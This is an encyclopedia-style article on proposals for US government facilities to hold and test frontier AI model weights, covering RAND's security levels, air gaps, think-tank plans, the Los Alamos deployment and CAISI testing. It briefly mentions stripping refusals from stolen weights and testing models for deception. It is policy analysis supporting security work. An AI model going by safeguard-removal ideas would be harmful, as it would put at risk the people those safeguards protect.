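# Government-run secure facilities for holding and testing dangerous AI models

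## Model weights, security levels and what a government facility would do

A government-run secure facility for AI is a state-owned or state-controlled computing site where a government would store a powerful AI model's files, test the model, or both. The proposals concern frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. Supporters fear that a foreign state or criminal group will steal such a model, or that a company will release one before anyone outside the company has examined it. The subject became pressing in the United States in 2026 with models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks, as Hindustan Times reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026).

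### What weights are and why theft is final

An AI model of this kind consists of an architecture, which is the structure of its calculations, and weights, which are the very large set of numbers used in them. Training gradually adjusts the weights using enormous quantities of text and other data, and whatever the model learns is stored in them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices that companies keep in specialised data centres and sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

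Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The models are old now, but the gap between the two costs explains why someone would steal the weights. To use them, a thief would need only chips and the model's architecture, which RAND thought the thief might be able to infer from the weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy paper on government approval of frontier AI, treats possession of the weights as equivalent to having trained the model. RAND was more cautious. In a passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), it said that in some cases, though not all,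 a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost.

Model weights run to terabytes, but anyone with unthrottled access could copy them easily, according to *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), an AI Frontiers article on artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a target for spies. The owner still has the original, so may not notice the theft. Even an owner who notices can't undo it, because the thief can make more copies and send them anywhere, and no recall or software update will reach them.

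A company that runs a model on its own machines can watch what customers ask for, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. The model's own refusals also offer little protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

It is hard to know how often model weights have been leaked or stolen. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It based this count on press reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both can be true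 if a leak by people with permitted access does not count as theft. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that states have not stolen weights, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Weights are also the part of an AI company's work that a secure building can most easily protect. A company can hold them on a few guarded servers, and most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the full files. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast weights with the know-how for building models, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' heads. A secure building can do much less to protect that know-how.

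### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of how well a site protects model weights use a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND consulted 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to develop the scale. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker the level is meant to stop | Rough upper size of one operation | Examples |
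|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
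| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | 100 people with varied expertise, one year, $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

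The attacker's budget in the table grows a million-fold from SL1 to SL5, and RAND is less confident in the defence at the highest level. It wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it and adds its own. The number of independent security layers RAND asks for rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

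RAND said the scale was a guide for security teams, not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Whether a facility "meets SL5" is therefore a judgement on which competent people may differ.

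Companies' current security levels are also partly guesswork. Thiergart, who co-leads the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She stressed that no company states this publicly. Designs aimed at SL5 exist on paper, including RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026).

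### Kinds of access, and the air gap

Black-box access to a model is permission only to send it inputs and read its outputs, without access to its weights. Anyone who uses a public chatbot has this kind of access. White-box access is permission to inspect or alter the model's weights and internal activity, for example to retrain it or to trace how it arrives at an answer.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, lists the work for which a computer system needs direct access to the weights: training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), studying a model's inner workings, and inference (the ordinary running of a model). During inference, the machine that answers a chatbot's users has the weights, although the users do not. That machine must be guarded because whoever controls it could in principle copy the model. A facility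 can therefore hold a full set of weights and still give nearly all of the model's users only black-box access.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others found such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories would not require direct read access to the full frontier model's weights, so the strictest rules would apply to small groups.

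An air-gapped computer system has no network connection to the outside world. Governments already use air gaps in the guarded rooms where they handle highly classified material. These rooms often have thick concrete walls, and staff leave phones, USB drives and fitness trackers outside. The draft SL5 standard calls for an air-gapped network, though the network may link several sites through encrypted lines. An air gap removes the easiest route for a remote thief, but it also prevents a company from serving customers over the internet, which is how AI companies earn much of their money. It is also an incomplete defence, because RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes digital access to air-gapped networks, bribery, extortion and tampering with equipment before delivery.

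### Three jobs for a state facility

Proposals for "a secure government facility" often run together three different jobs.

One role for a government facility is hosting. It would store a model's weights and run the model for users, mostly government staff doing sensitive work. RAND's scale has a category for this, "on-premises deployment", in which an organisation other than the developer runs the model independently.

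A government facility could also test models before release, running them only to look for dangerous abilities or faults. Any public release would happen elsewhere. In the United States, much of this work is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that examiners can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's body for testing frontier models.

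The remaining job is emergency custody, in which the state takes in a company's model after somebody discovers, once it has been trained, that it is too dangerous to leave under ordinary protection. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, explicitly proposes this role in an essay. IFP calls for small pilot sites that would run models but not train them from scratch. The sites would serve government clients in normal times and act as "emergency" secure facilities for models "discovered to be critical to secure after training".

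The differences are clear in the case of a newly trained model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. If a defence agency wants to use it on secret files, hundreds of analysts need it every day for years, but they need only black-box access, and only a small technical staff goes near the machines. If the company wants to release the model and officials want to test it first, a dozen examiners need it for a few weeks. They want a version without safeguards, and for some questions they may want the weights. If the tests go badly and everyone agrees that the company's own data centre is not safe enough, the site has to accept the weights at short notice and keep them indefinitely. Hardly anyone then needs to use the model, and the people with access mainly look after the files.

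These demands lead to different designs. A hosting site needs enough chips for all its users. A testing site can be far smaller, but it must admit outside experts and their software. A site for emergency custody might need little computing power if it only stores the model, but it has to be ready before anyone knows it will be needed. Thiergart and colleagues warn that construction and hardware purchases take years of planning. Custody also achieves little if less secure copies of the weights remain at the company, a problem that affects hosting and testing less. RAND lists such extra copies among the routes to theft.

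### Who might own and run a site

CAISI and UK AISI test models, and neither was set up to guard a large data centre. The proposals also often mention the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Energy Department because both have long experience with secrets. The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts communications and protects government systems. It has a key role in the government's new voluntary model-testing programme, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The Energy Department oversees the country's nuclear weapons complex and owns a network of national laboratories, where scientists do open and classified research.

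Most of those laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated, meaning that the state owns the site and an outside organisation, such as a university or a company, runs it under contract. IFP's essay recommends a similar arrangement for full-scale AI facilities, with government ownership and operation through public-private partnerships. Because the owner and the daily operator can be different bodies, a proposal for a "government facility" leaves open whose employees would control access.

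### Five views

Opinions on whether such facilities should exist, and in what form, fall into five groups:

- The state should own data centres that hold and run the most dangerous models.
- The state needs a small secure site for testing models, and has no need to host them for general use.
- Private companies should keep the models in their own data centres, under security conditions that the government sets.
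- Examiners can test models adequately while the developer keeps the weights, so the state does not have to receive them.
- The state should not hold frontier models, whether to run them, to test them or to keep them safe.

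## The view that the state should own data centres for dangerous models

People who want the state to own data centres for the most dangerous AI models usually start by arguing that companies have too little incentive to protect them. The theft of a powerful model, in their view, would hurt the public far more than the company that lost it, and a company that spent heavily on preventing theft would fall behind rivals that didn't. They conclude that companies left to themselves will buy too little protection and that the government has to make up the difference. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) state the premise in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, where they call the security of the leading AI companies "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision".

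The IFP essay makes the argument more fully. It calls for a national "sprint" to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, which the same writers introduced.

### Who bears the cost of a theft

IFP accepts that AI companies have strong reasons to guard their intellectual property, but argues that they bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises a model. In its example, a foreign state plants a backdoor (a hidden way in) and saves it for a war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay to find it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision.

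Suppose, using invented figures, that a security measure costs $500 million and cuts the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the measure saves it $200 million on average, so the company will sensibly refuse to buy it. If the same theft would also do $20 billion of damage to everyone else, the measure is worth $2.2 billion to the country as a whole.

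This step is sound, but its strength depends on the model. If a stolen model would mostly help a competitor write software more cheaply, the company bears much of the loss and may have enough reason of its own to protect the model. The argument is strongest for models that could help someone attack power grids or make weapons. Sella Nevo of RAND made a similar distinction when he told AI Frontiers that a state AI project would need SL5 only if it were so important that other states' top-priority operations against it had to fail.

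### Whether security slows a company down

According to IFP, American AI companies compete so intensely that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it alone invests heavily in security. A footnote in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the American firm Gladstone AI, cites a former OpenAI researcher who said the company's leaders know about the risk of Chinese espionage and don't care. He said they would not lose their jobs over bad security but would lose "all their power and chance at glory" if better security made them fall behind. He added that he was guessing and had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

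Harris and Harris's own explanation is that most executives underestimate how good state spies are. If they are right, intelligence officers could brief executives on the threat. But an executive who already understands the threat and expects at most a minor punishment will act differently only if the government introduces a rule, a penalty or a subsidy.

IFP does not measure how much strong security would slow a company, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown. The disadvantage also depends on a company acting alone, since no American developer would lose ground to another if the government required the same measures of all of them. Several IFP staff have since applied this concern to AI policy in general. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes among its five criteria that a measure should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies.

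A common rule could still slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Harris and Harris answer that a lead is worth nothing if spies can copy the technology behind it. They describe a scenario that national security professionals told them was quite possible. In it, an American company comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks. China then steals what it needs to reproduce the work, quietly sabotages the company, and gives the stolen technology to its own firms to finish.

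### From weak protection to state ownership

IFP cites companies' public commitments as evidence that they buy too little protection. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, a security level meant to stop individual professional hackers, for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. IFP interprets OpenAI's commitments as including no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

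Companies may do more than they publicly promise. Thiergart estimated that their security in 2025 was slightly better than these promises required but well short of SL5. Harris and Harris, who are severe critics, also found that most of the companies had improved their security somewhat since Gladstone's previous report in 2024. Competition has not stopped companies from investing in security, but no public evidence suggests that they will reach SL5 without help.

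All this supports some kind of government action, but not state ownership in particular. A government could set one security standard for every developer, or make companies pay for the damage that follows a theft. Either would correct the incentives and let companies keep their models.

The case for ownership needs a further reason, and IFP's best one is that the country would have to start building a secure facility years before national security depended on it. IFP argues that no existing or planned facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, and that nobody is likely to build one without government support. A company has little reason to spend billions on a building for a model that may never exist, especially if its rivals would also benefit. Governments do pay for emergency reserves, and IFP cites the Strategic Petroleum Reserve,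 the American emergency stock of oil, as a pattern for stockpiling AI components.

IFP also wants the government to contribute skills that companies can't buy. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a real adversary would, using physical break-ins, deception of staff and undisclosed software flaws. Some exercises would start with an insider's credentials. But agencies could also do this at a private data centre, and IFP says that either government agencies or companies could use the tools from its sprint. Its case for state ownership therefore rests mainly on who would pay for a secure site before anyone needed it.

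### The sprint to SL5

IFP's programme covers hardware, software, staff, buildings and support services such as counterintelligence. Two White House bodies, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, would coordinate the agencies over two to three years. The goal is "optionality", IFP's term for the ability to raise a system's security to SL5 quickly if needed. Companies would not have to adopt every measure at once, and IFP argues that preparing the tools does not in itself slow AI development.

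The plan for buildings has three stages, starting with a feasibility study by CAISI, the Defense Department and the Energy Department. They would examine whether existing government or commercial sites could be refitted, what a new building would require, what legal powers the government would need and how the site would operate.

CAISI is in a poor position to do its share of the study. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the unit, whose new name includes the phrase "Super Intelligence", receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader in November 2026, and several staff had left. The two large departments could carry out the study without CAISI, but they would lose the government's main source of experience in testing frontier models.

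In the second stage, the Defense or Energy Department would fund or build prototypes, small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. Engineers would use the sites to test individual SL5 components, train staff and solve design problems before the government committed to anything larger.

The Defense or Energy Department would then lead full-scale construction, together with the Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce. IFP puts the cost at "tens of billions" of dollars but gives no breakdown, so it is hard to say how much computing power the money would buy. The Defense Department would handle physical security, and the intelligence agencies would watch for spies. AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers and specialist builders would have to take part. Only vetted people needed to run the site could enter.

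The order of the stages limits the financial risk, because the government could stop after the study or the prototypes having spent only a small part of the total. In its 2026 design for secure data centres, RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping now.

### Prototypes as emergency homes

IFP proposes that working prototypes could also house finished models in an emergency. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it once it is finished. By then the weights are on the company's own servers, and a company at SL2 or SL3 cannot reach SL5 in a few weeks.

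The prototypes' everyday work for government clients makes the emergency role more practical. A site left empty until a crisis would have untested equipment and inexperienced guards, whereas a prototype in daily use would have trained staff who had already fixed problems in its procedures. The prototype would also be useful even if no emergency ever came.

A drawback of daily use is that a small prototype full of government work has no spare chips, so officials would have to decide in advance whose work stops when a dangerous model arrives. They would also need to settle whether the company may refuse to hand the model over, which IFP leaves to the study of legal powers.

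A harder problem is that the prototype protects a model only from the day it arrives. During months of training, the weights sit in the company's less secure data centre, and a spy who copied them there would still have the copy after the company moved the original. An emergency facility helps most if no one has stolen the weights yet, or if news of the discovery is what attracts thieves. Anyone who believes that foreign spies are already inside the companies will want the state to step in much earlier.

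### Gladstone AI's national project

Harris and Harris write that all the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). They spent a year studying how the United States could run a national project to build superintelligence, and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, cyber specialists, data-centre builders, constitutional lawyers and AI researchers.

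Their proposal goes further than IFP's, whose prototypes would receive finished models. The Gladstone project would develop the models inside a secure site from the beginning, because Harris and Harris think nobody can add adequate security afterwards. They call for a new data centre that would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and warned in April 2025 that construction might have to start within months.

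Harris and Harris would also have the project work with intelligence agencies to disrupt similar projects in rival countries, using new AI abilities as they appeared. IFP wants to stop other states from stealing American models, while Harris and Harris also want to stop them from building their own. This would give rival governments more reason to attack the site, so it would need stronger protection.

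They are less definite about ownership. In their introduction, they leave open whether the government should nationalise the companies or put them under contract. They do insist on a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. This requirement bears on the fear of concentrated power behind the opposition to any state custody.

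The evidence for the central claim is uneven. Company insiders told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and one researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Outsiders can't check these anonymous accounts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed case. Harris and Harris also cite public cases, including deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets, and the theft of a Microsoft encryption key. These cases show that Chinese spies and hackers target American technology companies, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

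Staffing is another obstacle. The Manhattan Project, the usual comparison, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI vetted all of them. AI Frontiers notes that a standard government background check now takes months or even years, and that by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. Harris and Harris consider the many Chinese nationals in American laboratories a serious security risk, but a project that excluded them would lose much of the available talent.

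Researchers could also decline to come. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. This is a much smaller problem for IFP's prototypes, because they need guards, technicians and a few engineers, and the researchers who build the models can stay where they are.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

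The nearest thing to a precedent is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs. On 30 January 2025, the laboratory announced that it would run OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer that was moving to a classified network (The Washington Times, 2025). OpenAI agreed to supply o1 or another model from the same series of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

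Joshua Keating visited Los Alamos National Laboratory in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. He reported that OpenAI had brought the weights of its o3 model there in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. Technicians installed them on Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado has 2,560 chips that each combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, and it ranked nineteenth among the world's supercomputers in August 2025.

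Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three main nuclear weapons laboratories, share the system. They type questions at their desktop computers much as the public does with ChatGPT, so most of them appear to have black-box access, even though the model's full weights are in a government building. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

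At first the scientists used o3 for many kinds of research. By late August 2025 Venado was on the classified network and its work had narrowed to national security. The laboratory said this work included studies of how plutonium ages and of safeguards against biological threats. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and Venado uses records from more than 1,000 earlier tests to simulate how the weapons would behave under stress. Moving Venado to the classified network cut off several unclassified research projects. Partly for that reason, Los Alamos planned to open two more AI machines, Mission and Vision, in summer 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less secret science.

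Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on safety. But a company can't supervise a closed system remotely, as it does its own online service. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, OpenAI's later agreement with the Defense Department, made in early 2026, instead confines the models to the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safeguards and can update the software that checks for forbidden uses. OpenAI argued that this made its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons easier to enforce. Some companies will probably resist letting a state hold their weights for the same reason.

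The case shows that a company will hand over the weights of a current model, that couriers can deliver them without using a network, and that a government laboratory can then run the model for scientists at several sites. It is weaker evidence about emergencies. Although everyone involved was willing and the supercomputer already existed, the weights were delivered about four months after the announcement, and the laboratory reported o3 at work on the classified network about seven months after it. Los Alamos has not publicly claimed to protect the weights at SL5.

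Keeping valuable commercial models at nuclear laboratories also carries risks. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that officials could mistake an attempt to steal a company's model for reconnaissance of nuclear systems, and retaliate far more strongly than they would against ordinary industrial espionage. Fear of such retaliation might deter some thieves. CSIS is most worried about the less restricted networks around the classified ones, and about partner organisations with weaker security, so a sealed hosting site would avoid part of the danger. A government could avoid more of it by choosing a Defense Department site with no nuclear role.

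### The nuclear security agency's classified cloud

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has since added a second kind of classified computing. In June 2026 it announced a cloud system, set up with Amazon Web Services, for Secret/Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). "Restricted Data" is the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. The system is the first cloud approved for such information across the whole agency, and it links laboratories, factories and other sites that are far apart. Staff will use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis.

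The cloud will also run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The cloud may therefore become another place where government scientists use advanced models on secret material. However, NNSA's announcement names no frontier model, and it describes a joint arrangement with a commercial cloud provider, which is quite different from the state-owned sites that IFP has in mind.

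Venado and the NNSA cloud both serve government use, but neither holds a model that someone judged too dangerous to leave with its maker. OpenAI supplied o3 so that weapons scientists could work with it, and kept offering the same model to the public from its own data centres. There is still no publicly known precedent for emergency custody, the role in which a state site would matter most.

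## The view that the state needs a small secure site for testing

Some people want the state to build only a small, very secure site for testing and leave everyday hosting to others, since testing needs far less computing power. They still expect officials to hold a model's weights at times, because they think some tests require the weights.

### The CAISI+ proposal

The most detailed American plan of this kind is *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy organisation in Washington. A fellow in one of the federation's training programmes wrote the memo, which proposes enlarging CAISI into "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff.

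CAISI+ would test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception, carry out and fund research on making AI reliable, and handle emergencies. Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to put warnings in the President's Daily Brief (the daily intelligence summary) and to call urgent meetings of senior security officials.

The argument for a secure building starts from the claim that some tests require full access to the weights, though what such tests add is disputed. The tester has to store and run a copy of the model, which a thief could steal. Some tests also use government secrets, such as questions about nuclear weapon design, which would give foreign spies another reason to break in. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that CAISI+ needs an air-gapped core built to SL5. Without one, it argues, CAISI+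 could not take in weights at an acceptable risk, and its tests would be severely limited.

Less sensitive tests would run elsewhere, on computers at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a different arrangement in a summary it published under the same title. CAISI+ would borrow secure rooms and computers from the Energy and Defense Departments for top-secret work that the Commerce Department cannot originate itself. If so, some of the most secret tests would take place outside CAISI+'s own expensive core.

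Building the testing site to SL5, the highest security level, would keep the government from adding a new weak point, but it would not make the model any harder to steal from its developer. The company keeps its own copy of the weights during the tests, and its security is probably well below SL5, so a sensible thief would attack the company instead. A better reason for SL5 is to protect the government's own material, since no company holds a set of nuclear-design questions together with a record of how well a model answered them. Protecting the weights would become a stronger reason if companies improved their security and the testing site became the easier target.

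### What the site would cost

The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of setting up CAISI+ at $155–275 million, and gives several existing budgets for comparison.

| Organisation or facility | Cost |
|---|---|
| CAISI, mid-2025 | $10 million a year |
| CAISI+, set-up | $155–275 million |
| CAISI+, operation | $67–155 million a year |
| UK AISI, initial funding | £100 million (about $125 million) |
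| Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, operation | $200–300 million a year |
| A standard Energy Department supercomputing facility, construction | $400–600 million |

CAISI+ would cost roughly seven to fifteen times as much each year as CAISI did in 2025. It would still be very cheap compared with the full-scale facilities in the Institute for Progress's essay, which would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. Even if those facilities cost only $20 billion, the highest set-up figure for CAISI+ would be less than 2 per cent of that.

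Very little of the money would go on processors. The federation thinks it might be enough to have 128 to 512 of the best available graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's AI projects, cites a price of $30,000 for an H100, a leading processor of 2023. At that price the processors would cost between $3.8 million and $15.4 million, at most a tenth of the set-up budget. Newer processors and the equipment around them would cost more, but doubling the number of processors would still be a fairly small expense. Much of what SL5 requires, such as guards, vetted staff and checks on equipment before delivery, costs nearly as much for 128 processors as for 512.

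The price of SL5 is also the least reliable part of the budget, because nobody can give a firm price for a building that depends on unfinished research. The federation accepts that reaching this level will take new research, and it relies on Gladstone AI's finding that no existing data centre or AI laboratory could keep out the most capable states.

The federation wanted CAISI+ to be fully operational by early 2027, with construction of the SL5 core starting 12 to 18 months after work on the plan began. In the meantime, CAISI would use classified computers at Energy Department laboratories. This timetable leaves little room for the years of planning that Thiergart and colleagues expect, and CAISI's budget had not grown by 2026. The federation has since published another plan, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, for a government-funded research centre under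 the Commerce Department.

### Where the estimate of 128 to 512 processors comes from

The federation credits its estimate of the number of processors to unnamed "other researchers", who made it for a "Trusted AI Verification and Evaluation Cluster". The likely source is *A Trusted AI Compute Cluster for AI Verification and Evaluation*, a March 2024 blog post by Lennart Heim, who researches AI and computing power.

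The idea of a trusted cluster predates Heim's post and comes from arms control. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how an inspector could check that a developer had followed agreed rules when training a model. In his scheme, the two sides share an air-gapped set of chips that they both trust. The developer brings in the finished weights, the training data and the training records. The chips rerun short pieces of the training to check the records, and the inspector then runs tests on the weights. The cluster can be small because it reruns only samples of the training.

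*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a physical arrangement that could suit a national testing site. The inspecting side would supply, guard and operate the machines. The developer's side would control everything around the machines, so it could block radio signals, watch the operators' screens and search people as they left. At an American site, a company's guards could then stop government examiners from leaving with its weights. The federation doesn't propose this arrangement, but it would address a fear any company is likely to have about handing over its most valuable files.

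A cluster for inspections has a narrower purpose than CAISI+, which would have to test models from several companies and sometimes respond to an emergency at the same time. The range of 128 to 512 is therefore a rough guide, but it is small compared with what developers use for training. The federation cites the 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and the 200,000 processors in xAI's Colossus cluster.

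### How many models would fit

Mistral Large 4, a published model, gives a rough check on the estimate. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each parameter takes one byte (8 bits), the weights total about 1,050 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model needs at least 14 H100s.

A running model also needs working memory to keep track of the text in each conversation, and fourteen processors would leave only 70 gigabytes for this. Sixteen would leave 230 gigabytes and fill two ordinary eight-processor servers. At sixteen processors per copy, a site with 128 processors could run eight copies of Mistral Large 4 at once, and a site with 512 could run 32.

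The sites could run far fewer copies of a larger model. Leading American companies generally don't publish the size of their models, and Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of secure AI computing, notes that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. A model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 10 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. The smaller site's 128 processors have 10.24 terabytes of memory in total, so it could barely load one copy, while the larger site could run three or four. Processors with more memory would ease the problem, and the federation assumes the best available ones.

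After loading the model, the site also has to run the tests. Many tests of dangerous abilities now involve agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. As an invented example, suppose examiners give a model 200 hacking tasks and ten eight-hour attempts at each, for a total of 16,000 hours of work. If each of the eight copies can handle 20 attempts at once, the site will finish in 100 hours, or about four days. If every attempt lasts a week, the same set of tests will take almost three months. Longer attempts also use more working memory, so each copy would probably handle fewer at once.

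Retraining a model takes even more memory. Examiners might retrain one to see how easily a thief could remove its refusals, or to bring out an ability that earlier tests had missed. As a rule of thumb, retraining all of a model's weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer has to store several other numbers alongside each weight. Mistral Large 4 would need 16.8 terabytes, or the memory of 210 processors, not counting working memory. A site with 128 processors couldn't retrain it this way, but it could use methods that need less memory because they train only a small set of added numbers.

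The lower figure is enough for short tests of one model of this size, and a site near the upper figure could also have room for retraining or for a second company's model. The federation suggests that CAISI+ might draw on a pilot scheme for reserve computing power during a crisis. Those machines would help with less sensitive work, but examiners could not put closely guarded weights on them unless the machines had the same protection as the core.

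### What CAISI already does

CAISI already tests frontier models without such a site. In 2024 its parent agency made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give the government access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI signed agreements with three companies in May 2026. It does some of its testing in classified settings, where examiners can use secret material.

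CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by then, which is good evidence that officials can do useful work under voluntary agreements and on a very small budget, but doesn't show how much the examiners missed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

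Access for one agency also does not guarantee access for another. IFP reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, hospitals and other essential services, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. CISA needed permission to use the model, which a new building would not have provided.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump tried to make access more regular with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on 2 June 2026. Its section on new models gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing system in consultation with other agencies, including CAISI's parent agency. There is a separate dispute over which agency should lead.

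The agencies first have to develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at cyber operations, and then choose a threshold on it. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well or badly on the benchmark. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible, although the agencies may share their assessments with developers.

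Only cyber abilities count towards this threshold, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen would not be covered. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

The agencies must also design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run essential services. The government and the company choose some of those partners together, so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses in their systems early.

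The 30 days are therefore a maximum and come before a limited release to partners, and the public launch may be some time later. In the hypothetical example above, a site with eight copies of the model could finish its eight-hour tests within the period but not its week-long ones. To run the longer tests, officials would need more processors or a company willing to give them more time.

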